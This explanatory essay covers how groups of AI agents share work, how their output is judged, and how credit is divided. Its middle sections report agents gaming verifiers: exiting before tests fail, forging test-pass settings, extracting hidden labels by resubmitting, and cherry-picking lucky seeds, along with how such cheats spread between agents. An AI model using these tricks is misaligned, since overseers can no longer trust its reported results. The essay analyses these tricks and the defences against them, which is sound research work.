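The faster agent needs 8 hours working alone. If both agents start each stage from the latest improvement, each stage takes only the shorter of their two times, for a total of 4 hours. Let *X*ᵢⱼ be the time agent *i* needs for stage *j*. When agents work independently, the first one finishes after minᵢ Σⱼ *X*ᵢⱼ, the lowest total time of any agent. A group that shares improvements finishes after Σⱼ minᵢ *X*ᵢⱼ, the sum of the fastest times for each stage, which is never longer than the fastest agent's total.

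The difference grows with the number of stages. Suppose a job needs ten improvements, each of which takes one agent an hour on average, with the same chance of success every minute. Within five hours, a single agent finishes about 3% of the time, and at least one of five independent agents finishes about 15% of the time. Five agents that share each improvement finish more than 99.9% of the time.

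The model assumes that improvements pass between agents instantly and with no overhead, and that the agents then search independently. If five agents all pursue the same idea after each breakthrough, they are no faster than one. The speed-up equals the number of distinct searches, which may be much smaller than the number of agents. This is why the rule requires an agent to keep one variation.

The model also assumes that a verifier can confirm each improvement as it happens. If agents learn their score only at the end, the job has a single stage, so the two formulas give the same answer and sharing has no advantage.

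### Small budgets and missing scores

Agents have to spend time reading and writing before they have anything worth sharing. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, independent agents were ahead of communicating ones until each agent had produced about 400,000 output tokens. Five communicating agents that split one agent's allowance of moves did worse than the single agent on both games tested. In the digit-recognition task, the group trailed for about the first hour of its 96-hour run.

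The other limit appeared on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 practical computing jobs whose official tests run only after the agents have finished. Single agents completed 52.5% of the jobs, and pairs that communicated completed 60.7%. Pairs that worked independently completed 62.4%, counting a job as complete if either agent succeeded. Agents could run some tests of their own, but these were often partial. When the job was to set up a mailing list, the available test checked whether people could subscribe but not whether they could unsubscribe or receive announcements. An agent that passed this test might recommend a broken solution to its partner.

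The difference between the communicating and independent pairs is too small to show that communication does harm, especially since the researchers ran only two trials with communicating pairs. The comparison also favoured the independent agents, because they submitted two results and the communicating pair submitted one.

A group without a reliable score has to judge which members to believe. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) found that teams performed 6.3% to 41.1% worse than their expert member could have done, even when the researchers told them who the expert was. The agents blended expert and non-expert opinions instead of deferring to the expert, and larger teams did this more. Compromise also limits how far one malicious or mistaken member can mislead the team, so instructing agents to defer more readily would lose some of that protection.

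Park and colleagues think the verifier explains why their groups succeeded where these teams failed. A measured score lets an agent adopt a good idea without first deciding whether its author is an expert. This is plausible, but the two sets of experiments differed in more than the verifier. Neither ran the same group on the same task with and without the score, which would have tested the explanation directly.

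### Many small teams or one large team

Best-of-*N* and communication can be combined. Wang and colleagues divided a fixed number of agents into several small teams, let the members of each team share a forum, and kept the best team's result. Team size can range from one, where every agent works independently, to the total number of agents, where they all share one forum.

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose team scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The expected best score among *N* teams is then μ + σ*a*, where *a* is the expected largest of *N* draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The value of *a* is 0 for one team, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for 100.

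A rough formula for *a* comes from asking what level one draw in *N* exceeds. The chance of exceeding a high level *u* shrinks roughly as e^(−*u*²/2). Setting this equal to 1/*N* gives *u* = √(2 ln *N*). A budget of *B* agents in teams of *k* pays for *N* = *B*/*k* teams, so:

expected best ≈ μ + σ√(2 ln(*B*/*k*))

Both μ and σ depend on team size. Larger teams may raise μ, but they leave fewer teams to choose from, which reduces the second term. The logarithm keeps this loss small when the budget is large. The formula shows this pattern but overestimates the actual values, giving 3.03 instead of 2.51 for 100 draws, so the exact values are better for predictions.

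Graph Node Classification, a machine-learning task scored from 0 to 100, works as an example. Single agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, and teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. For a budget of 100 agents, the model predicts:

- 100 single agents: 52.1 + 11.8 × 2.51 = 81.7
- ten teams of ten: 79.0 + 8.5 × 1.54 = 92.1

The measured values were 81.5 and 95.1. If single agents and teams had equally wide spreads, a team's mean would have to be 0.97 standard deviations higher to make up for having fewer attempts. In this case, the team's mean was higher by 2.3 of the single agents' standard deviations. A single team of 100 gets nothing from the second term, because there is no other team to choose from. Such a team would have to average 92.1 to match the predicted result for ten teams of ten.

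Wang and colleagues made the same comparison on 12 tasks, again with their small Qwen model. Each task in the table has its own scale, and higher scores are always better.

| Task | Best of 100 agents | Best of ten teams of ten | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal mathematical proofs | 19.0 | 54.8 | +188% |
| Graphics-chip code (KDA) | 11.83 | 16.54 | +40% |
| Graphics-chip code (SwinMLP) | 6.29 | 8.33 | +32% |
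| Groundwater pollution source | 89.3 | 109.0 | +22% |
| Graph Node Classification | 81.5 | 95.1 | +17% |
| Browser security | 6.00 | 7.00 | +17% |
| Load balancing | 0.750 | 0.820 | +9% |
| Gravity survey | 33.1 | 34.6 | +5% |
| Structural design | 11.50 | 11.70 | +2% |
| Advertisement placement | 77.3 | 77.8 | +1% |
| Choosing data to label | 0.560 | 0.550 | −2% |
| Graphics-chip code (Kimi-Linear) | 2.36 | 2.16 | −8% |

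The average gain is 27%, but only about 12% without the proof task. On that task, independent agents using a stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, beat teams using the same model by about one point at every budget. Across the eight tasks that the researchers repeated with this model, teams led throughout on three and roughly tied on another three. Teams seem to help most when a task is still hard for the model. Each task had only 10 or 11 team runs, so the "best of ten teams" is close to the score of one exceptionally good team, and the team figures are less certain than the others.

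On nine of the 12 tasks, the bell-curve model correctly predicted whether teams would win. It did poorly when the scores did not follow a bell curve. On the KDA task, for example, single agents' scores clustered just below a ceiling of about 12, which the teams exceeded. The model predicted a gain of 0.8%, but the actual gain was 40%.

Part of the benefit comes from communication and part from having several teams. One team of ten beat the best of ten independent agents on eight of the twelve tasks. It lost on the groundwater problem, 76.5 to 79.9, because team scores varied widely. The best of ten such teams still easily beat the best of 100 independent agents.

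Single large teams did worse. On all four tasks tested, the average score was lower with 100 agents than with 64. Ten teams of ten beat one team of 100 by 8% to 30%, and on two tasks the team of 100 scored below the best of 100 agents that never communicated. Wang and colleagues attribute this to copying, which spreads good solutions quickly in a small team but makes a large one converge too early. Copying could have this effect, but the evidence is thin, with only one or two runs at each of these sizes. The forum's index also differed by team size, listing only the newest 100 posts and any unread ones for the largest teams but every title for teams of up to ten.

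The best team size depends on the task and the budget. With 100 agents, teams of ten did best on three of the four tasks, but on Graph Node Classification two teams of 50 both got a perfect score. With 20 to 30 agents, teams of two to six did best on several tasks. A small budget allows few attempts, so giving one up to make teams larger is a bigger loss.

A designer could also spend the same money on longer runs or a better model. Longer runs did little on Graph Node Classification, where single agents averaged 52.0 after six hours and 52.7 after twelve. Two agents sharing a forum for six hours cost the same as one agent for twelve and averaged 57.4. But the better of two independent agents averaged 57.6, so with two agents the gain came from the second attempt.

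The better model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was more competitive. A team of ten small-model agents cost about as much as one or two GPT-5.6 Sol runs. With a budget equal to five GPT-5.6 Sol runs, small-model teams won on four of eight tasks.

### How much time a larger group saves

These experiments mostly compare scores after a fixed time, but a designer with a deadline may care more about how soon a group can reach a given result. Economists who study research often describe the speed-up from *n* workers as *n*^λ, where λ (lambda) is usually between 0 and 1. If λ is 1, doubling the workers doubles the speed. If λ is lower, the workers get in one another's way, so λ is sometimes called the "stepping on toes" parameter.

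Understanding AI reports an estimate by Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for groups of GPT-5.6 Sol agents. Ord notes that this is close to economists' estimates for human teams. At these values, 100 agents work 10 to 25 times as fast as one. A job that takes one agent 100 hours would take 100 agents 4 to 10 hours, but would use 400 to 1,000 hours of agent time in total. Unlike Amdahl's law, this formula has no maximum speed-up, though each doubling of the group makes it only 41% to 62% faster.

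In Park and colleagues' model of successive improvements, λ would be 1 if every agent searched independently. Under that model, Ord's range would mean that 100 agents achieve as much as 10 to 25 independent searches.

Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 showed a similar pattern. The model's system card, which describes its abilities and risks, reports the largest improvement between one agent and ten and much smaller gains from larger groups, according to Understanding AI. After two hours, 100 agents were far ahead of groups of 10 and 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time. So in the compression example, 100 agents in one team might make sense if the designer needed a result that afternoon. If the designer had a whole week, Wang and colleagues' results suggest that it would be better to divide the agents into smaller teams.

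Little is known about much larger groups. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents in its September 2026 work on the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question in mathematics. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said he had no evidence that the work needed that many, and that 1,000 might have done nearly as well. OpenAI had not compared the two because running thousands of agents is so expensive. Brown gave most of the credit to the underlying model and less than 10% to the use of many agents.

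In LP85, a single agent with five times the usual moves still did much worse than a group of five. This is evidence that extra agents do more than save time, since otherwise one agent should match a group if it can work for long enough. But the result comes from one game and one fairly weak model, and nobody has shown the same for the kind of work that groups do over several days.

Estimates of λ may also go out of date as companies train models to work together and designers find better ways to share results. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* similarly argues that forecasts of technological progress must consider how quickly people get better at using many researchers at once, as well as how quickly the number of researchers grows.

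## How the group's work is judged

Agents can build on one another's best ideas only if they can tell which ideas are best. That judgement can come from a verifier, a separate judge agent, the other members of the group or a person. A poor judge does more damage to a group than to a single agent, because the group makes many attempts, keeps the highest-scoring ones and shares whatever earned those scores, including tricks that exploit the judge's mistakes.

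### Four kinds of judge

| Judge | What it examines | Cost | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | The output, or its behaviour on tests | Computing time, plus the effort of writing good tests | Work can pass the tests without doing the job |
| Judge agent | The work and any notes attached to it | At least one model call per piece of work | Persuasive wording, order of presentation, errors it shares with the author |
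| Peers | The work, and often the discussion behind it | Time the reviewers could have spent on the task | The same, plus a stake in the result |
| Human | Usually a small sample | Far more per hour than an agent | Disagreement between reviewers, convincing but wrong explanations |

A verifier takes few resources to run and can't be swayed by arguments, but it measures only what its tests cover. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small coding models against a verifier that ran the submitted code and the tests together. Some models learned to end the program with a success signal before any test could fail. Others returned an object that counts as equal to everything, or added a settings file that reported failed tests as passed. When the prompt described these tricks, the pass rate rose during training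 while the share of programs that really worked stayed near zero. Forbidding the tricks delayed and reduced them but did not prevent them.

A judge agent can read the code and notice such tricks, but the text around the code may also influence it. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) tests judges by leaving the code unchanged and attaching a confident but flawed explanation, or a note that one version refines the other. The order of the options can also matter. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from four families of open models compared pairs of answers in both orders and picked a different winner 55.4% of the time. A designer can ask in both orders and count a reversal as a tie, but this also discards any real preference the judge had.

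Agents that review their peers' work have the same weaknesses as judge agents. They may know the problem better, but if the best-scoring agent gets more computing time, each one gains by rejecting a rival's work. A separate judge can remove this conflict of interest, as the arbiter did in Anthropic's vulnerability search.

Human reviewers are expensive. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) paid their human researchers $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees. Humans also disagree with one another. In Awuni and colleagues' study, the two raters whose labels the researchers kept gave the same verdict on only 66.5% of 400 comparisons. People can be persuaded by wrong answers, too. Hu and colleagues cite earlier research in which training on human feedback made a model's wrong answers more convincing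 without making its answers more accurate.

### Why copies of a model miss the same errors

An agent that reviews a copy's work has the same weights as the author, so the gap in training that caused a mistake can also keep the reviewer from noticing it. Copies behave alike even without being told to. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once on its game project, 18 of them gave their code branch the same name. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how shared errors affect judging. Model judges marked a wrong answer as correct when they would have given the same answer themselves, so they overrated weaker models, especially those from the same company, and underrated models better than themselves.

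Agreement among several judges is thus weaker evidence than it appears. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, express this as the number of independent judges that would provide the same amount of evidence:

effective judges = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the number of judges and ρ (rho) is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. Ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, had a correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Adding more judges of this kind soon stops helping, because the formula's result cannot exceed 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.21, even a thousand judges would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones.

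The more accurate judges made more similar errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91% to 93% accurate on a standard set of comparisons, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. Choosing models from different companies therefore doesn't guarantee independence. Adding judges whose errors are more independent doesn't help if those judges are wrong much more often. Five weaker open models, added to a panel of six leading ones, doubled the panel's effective size from 1.9 to 3.8 independent judges, but the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the vote of GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

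The closest Hossain and colleagues came to testing exact copies was a pair of judges trained from the same model, with only the random seed changed. The pair's errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 across different models. Adding the second judge raised the panel's effective size by only 0.11.

Judges may also favour models like themselves, but this bias is hard to separate from quality, since a Qwen judge might prefer Qwen's answers because they are better. Awuni and colleagues dealt with this by comparing how different judges rated the same answers. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the others. All four model families showed a bias of this kind, ranging from 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it as text from other families, and adjusting for this difference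 reduced the measured bias by 61%.

Those were older open models. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong preference of this kind among leading models, so the size of the bias in current systems is uncertain. Shared errors are better established. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve, and that judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of automatic judge.

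A reviewer from another model family can still help. In *Chain-of-Models* (2026), adding a reviewer from the judge's own family raised the judge's accuracy from 66.5% to 74.0% on questions with a misleading appeal to authority. Reviewers from a different family did better on three of the four biases tested, though the best reviewer depended on the bias.

### How selection magnifies a flawed score

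If the designer keeps only the highest-scoring attempt, its score will tend to overstate its quality, even when the judge is unbiased. Suppose each attempt's score is its true quality plus random noise, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Variances add, so scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The best of 100 scores is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, or about 3.5. Quality accounts for half the variance, so on average it accounts for half of any score. The top-scoring attempt's true quality therefore averages only about 1.8.

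| Attempts | Average winning score | Average true quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

The attempt with the highest score is usually both good and lucky. Making more attempts still raises the winner's quality, but the amount by which its score overstates that quality grows just as fast. If scoring had no error, the best of 100 attempts would have a quality of 2.5. Scoring each of the 100 attempts four times and averaging the results would recover much of the quality lost to scoring error, giving a winner with a quality of about 2.2. Making 400 attempts and scoring each one once would give only about 2.1.

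An exploitable flaw in the judge is worse than noise in its scores. For example, a compression program that contained copies of the verifier's test files would get an unbeatable score. Suppose one attempt in 100 exploits such a flaw, and these attempts have an average true quality of 0. A group that makes 10 attempts will keep one of these programs about 10% of the time, but a group that makes 100 will keep one 63% of the time. The winner's average true quality is about 1.0 for the smaller group and 0.65 for the larger one.

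Scoring the winner again distinguishes luck from reward hacking. If the first score was lucky, a second one will average 1.8 instead of 3.5. A program that exploits a flaw in the judge will score just as well the second time, so only a different judge can expose it. Luck has the same effect however the agents behave, but reward hacking gets worse as they learn what the judge rewards and tell one another about it.

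### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Both effects appeared in an experiment that Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) summarises and Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, describe in full. The agents' task was to find ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model as its teacher. This stands in for the problem of humans supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score was the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

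PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (score with correct training labels − teacher's score)

If the teacher scored 60% and training on correct labels would have given 80%, a student that scored 75% would have a PGR of 0.75.

Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 each had their own workspace. They shared findings on a forum, uploaded code to common storage and sent predictions to a remote server, which returned a PGR score. The researchers removed the correct labels from the workspaces. They gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction and let it decide how to work.

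Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best result was 0.23. In five more days, the agents reached 0.97. They used 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 in computing and model fees, or $22 per agent-hour. When the agents had no separate starting directions, they soon settled on similar ideas and reached a little under three times the human result. The human baseline is modest, since two people had a week and the agents began with working versions of the humans' methods.

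The agents gamed the score in several ways that the researchers had not predicted:

- On mathematics tasks, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right. It had the strong model choose that answer and ignored the teacher.
- On coding tasks, where the model had to predict whether a program was correct, agents ran the programs against tests and read off the answers. They also worked out which programs came from the same model and which models were more often right.
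- Agents trained the same method with many random seeds, kept the one with the luckiest score, and used the resulting model to train the next.
- Agents extracted hidden labels from the server. An agent changed its prediction for one question, submitted everything again and checked whether the score rose. If it did, the new prediction was correct. The agents did this for the five questions they were least sure of.

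Patches to the environment led to new hacks. Limiting submissions worked only when the limit was very strict, around ten over hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same tricks.

Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries, so they do not account for the 0.97. Selection probably still inflated the score somewhat, because the agents could submit as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect turned their test data into data for choosing between methods.

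Results on other tasks give a better idea of what the agents had found. The researchers applied the two best methods from the original task, predicting which of two chat responses people prefer, to mathematics and coding. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, still twice the human baseline. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on coding.

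Anthropic then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system and found no statistically significant improvement. Its summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues describe it as one of several top ideas, with a score of 0.78. They report that it improved the production model by 0.5 points, and they suspect that their simple way of reading the model's preferences was the cause of the weak result. One trial of one method is little evidence about the others, but the 0.97 score doesn't predict how well the agents' ideas work elsewhere.

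### How cheating spreads

A forum that spreads good ideas can also spread hacks. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Agents worked on programming problems, each with one faulty test that correct code failed. They could submit correct code anyway, report the faulty test, or pass it with a trick that the instructions forbade.

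When GPT-5.6 Luna agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that kept a shared record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team's instructions stating that code was accepted if it passed the visible tests. Once a teammate's cheat appeared in the record as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

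Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, nearly always one labelled as rejected. Agents seem to treat acceptance as permission, since adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. But agents can still learn how to pass the test from a rejected cheat.

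Resetting an agent's session removed most of the influence that seeing an accepted cheat had on later work. In a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, 39% cheated.

Cheating also spread without any labels. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. The share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On the networks' next problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

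These rates depend on an unusually tempting task, because cheating was the only way to pass, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. They also depend on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, agents saw a hacking teammate's code from other tasks. With ten examples, Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier model, copied the settings-file trick in 85% of its submissions, while GPT-5.5 did so in fewer than 1%. A low rate can mean that a model follows the rules or that it didn't recognise the trick.

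Hu and colleagues set up chains in which each agent learned from the previous agent's passing code. On hard tasks, hacking continued in several chains after the agent that introduced it had left. In one chain it increased, as the code gained more persuasive justifications for the hack. Orchestrators also favoured hacking agents when assigning tasks, presumably because those agents passed more tests.

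An agent can cheat without consciously choosing to break a rule. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), agents working alone had to improve small models without training them on test data. The agents could state the rule, but GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly broke it on one benchmark because it did not recognise a distinction the rule relied on.

### Paying reviewers when nobody knows the answer

When no verifier exists and a human check would cost too much, peer prediction can encourage honest reviews. It rewards each reviewer according to how its reports relate to those of other reviewers. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) cites a 2004 paper by Prelec for the idea.

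Paying reviewers simply to agree would fail, because they could all approve everything. One solution is to subtract the agreement that would occur anyway. Suppose agents A and B review many programs, half of them good and half bad, and each judges 80% of them correctly, with independent errors. If both are honest, they agree on a program when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. Their verdicts on two different programs match 50% of the time. Each reviewer's pay is the difference between these rates:

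| What the reviewers do | Same program | Different programs | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report honestly | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| A approves everything, B is honest | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| A reverses its verdicts, B is honest | 32% | 50% | −0.18 |
| Both approve programs whose names start with A to M | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

The last row assumes that half the programs have such names. If B is honest, A does best by being honest too, and no one needs to know which programs are good. But if the two reviewers agree to base their reviews on the program's name, both earn nearly three times as much and their reviews are worthless. The payment rewards any information the reviewers have in common, whether or not it concerns quality.

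Copies of one model may give matching reviews without arranging to. Two copies that misjudge the same 20% of programs would agree on every program and earn 0.50 each, although their reviews were no more accurate than before. Peer prediction would also reward a shared habit, such as preferring long comments. It therefore works best when reviewers err independently and cannot talk to one another, conditions that copies with a shared forum do not meet.

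*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applied peer prediction to language models and found that the method resisted deception without a stronger model as judge. Its theorems cover a model that deceives on its own but not models that collude, a problem the paper leaves mostly to future research. Promised rewards have little effect on models, so a designer would have to use the peer prediction scores in training or to decide which reviewers to keep.

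### Making the score harder to game

Hidden test cases prevent agents from writing a program that just contains the answers. In Park and colleagues' packing puzzle, a separate service ran each program on 70 hidden cases and returned the score but never the cases. Repeated scores can still leak information, as the label extraction in Anthropic's experiment showed, so it is safer to also keep a set of tests on which the agents get no feedback. These tests need to come from a different source, because Wen and colleagues found that on mathematics and coding, methods exploiting patterns in the data also did well on their harder test questions.

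Scoring outside the agents' reach stops them from tampering with the scoring program. Hu and colleagues' stricter verifier ran the submitted function in an isolated process and compared its answers with the correct ones outside that process. This blocked all three tricks their models had learned. Isolation does not hide information that the score reveals, and Anthropic's scoring server was already remote.

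Chen and colleagues combined several of these measures in a follow-up to Anthropic's experiment. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, in small models. The agents submitted trained models to a separate evaluator and never saw the test questions. They also had to describe each method before seeing its results, and a monitor compared the description with the code. For all ten behaviours, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents did not know about.

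Chen and colleagues' monitoring flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%, for cheating. In 26 of these cases, an agent had rerun an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Only one flagged method, also a rerun, reached the top three on its leaderboard. The true rate may be higher, because the monitor that confirmed the cheating was the same model as the agents and could have missed the same things. The researchers also warn that their best score for each behaviour is biased upwards, because it is the highest of about 150 noisy scores.

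Rotating the criteria should make it less useful to learn any one of them, but the evidence for this is indirect. Chen and colleagues scored each method on three to five benchmarks and took the geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of 0. Methods that agents developed against a single benchmark did not generalise. This supports using varied criteria, but it is not evidence about changing them during a run. Rotation would make scores from different days hard to compare, so the designer would have to score the leading attempts again after each change.

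In Hu and colleagues' coding systems, review by a separate agent reduced the number of hacks delivered but also led to the rejection of some genuine solutions. Vaid's results suggest that work should be reviewed before it enters the shared log, since agents copy even rejected cheats. Warnings help if they come early. With one cheater in the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated. This fell to 12 after an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, and to 2 after another warning. But once the cheat had been accepted in the record, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

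Anthropic concluded from its own experiment that people must inspect both the results and the methods of automated researchers. The inspectors don't have to read everything. If a person had checked 50 of Chen and colleagues' 1,601 methods at random, they would have had about a 71% chance of finding at least one of the 39 flagged cheats. At an hour per check, this would have cost $7,500. Random checks are useful for estimating how common cheating is, but closely examining the few top-scoring methods is a cheaper way to avoid adopting a hacked result, because selecting heavily for high scores makes those methods the most likely to contain a hack.

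## Rewarding each agent for its contribution

A verifier can score a group's program without showing which of the ten agents earned the score. Working that out is called credit assignment. The designer needs to do it before giving some agents more computing time than others, deciding which to keep, or training them on the result.

### Free riding

Suppose an agent can do some work that raises the group's result by *b*, at a cost *c* to itself, and the *n* members split the gain equally. The agent gets back *b*/*n*, so if it is self-interested it does the work only when *b*/*n* is greater than *c*. The group as a whole gains whenever *b* is greater than *c*. When *b* is greater than *c* but less than *nc*, a self-interested agent therefore won't do the work, even though the group would gain from it.

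In the compression project, an agent might spend an hour of computing time writing up a failed experiment instead of improving its own score. The note might save the group five hours in total. If ten agents share that saving equally, the author gets back only half an hour, so it loses by writing the note. In a group of four, it would get back an hour and a quarter, so it would write the note.

The economist Bengt Holmström proved in 1982 that when nobody can see how much effort each member of a team makes, no rule for dividing all of the team's output among its members will lead self-interested members to make the right amount of effort. The temptation to slack when nobody can see it is called moral hazard. A member makes the right effort only if it receives the full value of what it adds. A team of ten would therefore have to pay out $10 for every extra dollar it produced, which it cannot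 do if the payments have to add up to the output. Holmström's solution was to bring in an outsider. The members get their shares only if the team reaches a target, and the outsider keeps all the output if the team falls short, so slacking can cost a member its whole share.

Designers of AI groups can sometimes avoid Holmström's problem. A trainer can give all ten agents the full group score, because a training score, unlike money, doesn't have to be split. Computing time used as a reward does have to be split, so if the designer has 100 spare hours, the agents' shares can't add up to more than 100.

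### What monitoring adds

Even when the designer can pay each agent as much as it likes, it may not be able to measure what the agents did. Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, models a designer that sees only a noisy measure of the team's total output. Each agent receives a fixed payment plus a bonus for every unit of measured output. The best bonus rate is

bonus rate = *q* / (1 + *rkV*)

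where *q* is the value of a unit of output, *r* is how strongly the agents dislike uncertain pay, *k* is how fast effort becomes costly, and *V* is the variance of the measurement error. With perfect measurement, *V* is zero and each agent gets the full value of what it adds. If *rkV* is 1, the best rate is half of that, and the agents make half the ideal effort.

In a second version of the model, a supervising agent spends resources on measurement, which reduces the error variance *V* in proportion. If the supervisor triples its monitoring in the example, the best bonus rate for the workers rises from *q*/2 to 3*q*/4. To give the supervisor a reason to monitor, Ray ties its pay to the same noisy measure. The supervisor dislikes uncertain pay as much as the workers do, so it reduces the noise for its own benefit, which also benefits the workers.

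Ray also finds that the designer should often respond to noisier measurement by making the team smaller instead of changing the bonus. If the error variance grows with the square of team size, the best bonus rate is *q*/2 however noisy the measure is. Doubling the underlying noise makes the best team about 29% smaller.

The paper is purely theoretical and assumes identical agents that respond to pay and dislike risk. Ray suggests that a machine might dislike risk because a run of low payments could use up its budget and shut it down. This may not apply to most language models, but noise is still a problem because selection and training will often reward the wrong behaviour if a score depends heavily on luck.

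### Three ways to divide the credit

Suppose agents A and B independently find the same improvement to the compression program, worth 60 points. Agent C finds a refinement that adds another 30 but only works on top of that improvement. A alone, B alone, or A and B together would score 60, and C alone would score 0. C with either or both of the others would score 90. There are three common ways to divide the 90 points.

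- Equal split: each agent receives 30.
- Difference reward: each agent receives the group's result minus the result without that agent. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed this rule for groups of learning programs. The group would still score 90 without A or without B, so they receive nothing. Without C it would score 60, so C receives 30.
- Shapley value: each agent receives the amount it adds when it joins the group, averaged over every order in which the agents could join.

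| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| A, C, B | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| C, A, B | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 35 | 35 | 20 |

For larger groups, the same average is

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

where φᵢ is agent *i*'s Shapley value, *v*(*S*) is the result that a set of agents *S* would achieve, and the sum covers every set that leaves out *i*. The fraction is the share of joining orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*.

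An equal split encourages agents to help one another, because everyone gains when the group's result rises. But it also encourages free riding, since A could stop work and still receive 30. If C stopped, its share would fall only from 30 to 20, so C will skip the refinement if it takes more than 10 points of effort, even though the refinement adds 30 to the group's result.

Difference rewards give C the full 30. An agent can't change the result the group would get without it, so it can raise its reward only by raising the group's result. The rule also discourages duplicate work, since A and B get no reward while both are there. However, if a designer dropped every agent with a reward of zero, both A and B would go and the group's score would fall from 90 to 0. The designer has to remove one agent at a time and recalculate. Once B has gone, A's difference reward is 90. Difference rewards also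 don't add up to the group's result. They total 30 in this example, and would total 180 if two agents were each indispensable to a result of 90. This doesn't matter for training scores, but it makes the rewards harder to use for dividing a fixed number of computing hours.

Shapley values always add up to the group's result, and agents that contribute the same receive the same. But they can give too much credit to an agent that duplicates another's work. Without B, A would receive 75 and C would receive 15. By repeating A's work, B receives 35 while adding nothing to the score, and C receives only 20 for a real improvement. The rule would reward the copying that Park and colleagues' protocol tries to prevent, though a second copy has some value as a backup if A might fail.

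### The cost of measuring a contribution

An equal split needs no measurements beyond the group's result. Difference rewards need one extra result for each agent. Exact Shapley values need a result for every set of agents: 8 sets for three agents, 1,024 for ten and about 10³⁰ for 100. A designer can estimate Shapley values from a random sample of the orders in which agents could join the group, but each order still needs up to one result per agent.

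An agent's contribution can be easy to measure if each agent wrote a separate part of the program, because the verifier can score the program again without that agent's part. But if other agents have read its posts and built on them, deleting its code doesn't remove its influence. The only direct test is then to run the whole group again without that agent, and the results of such runs vary widely.

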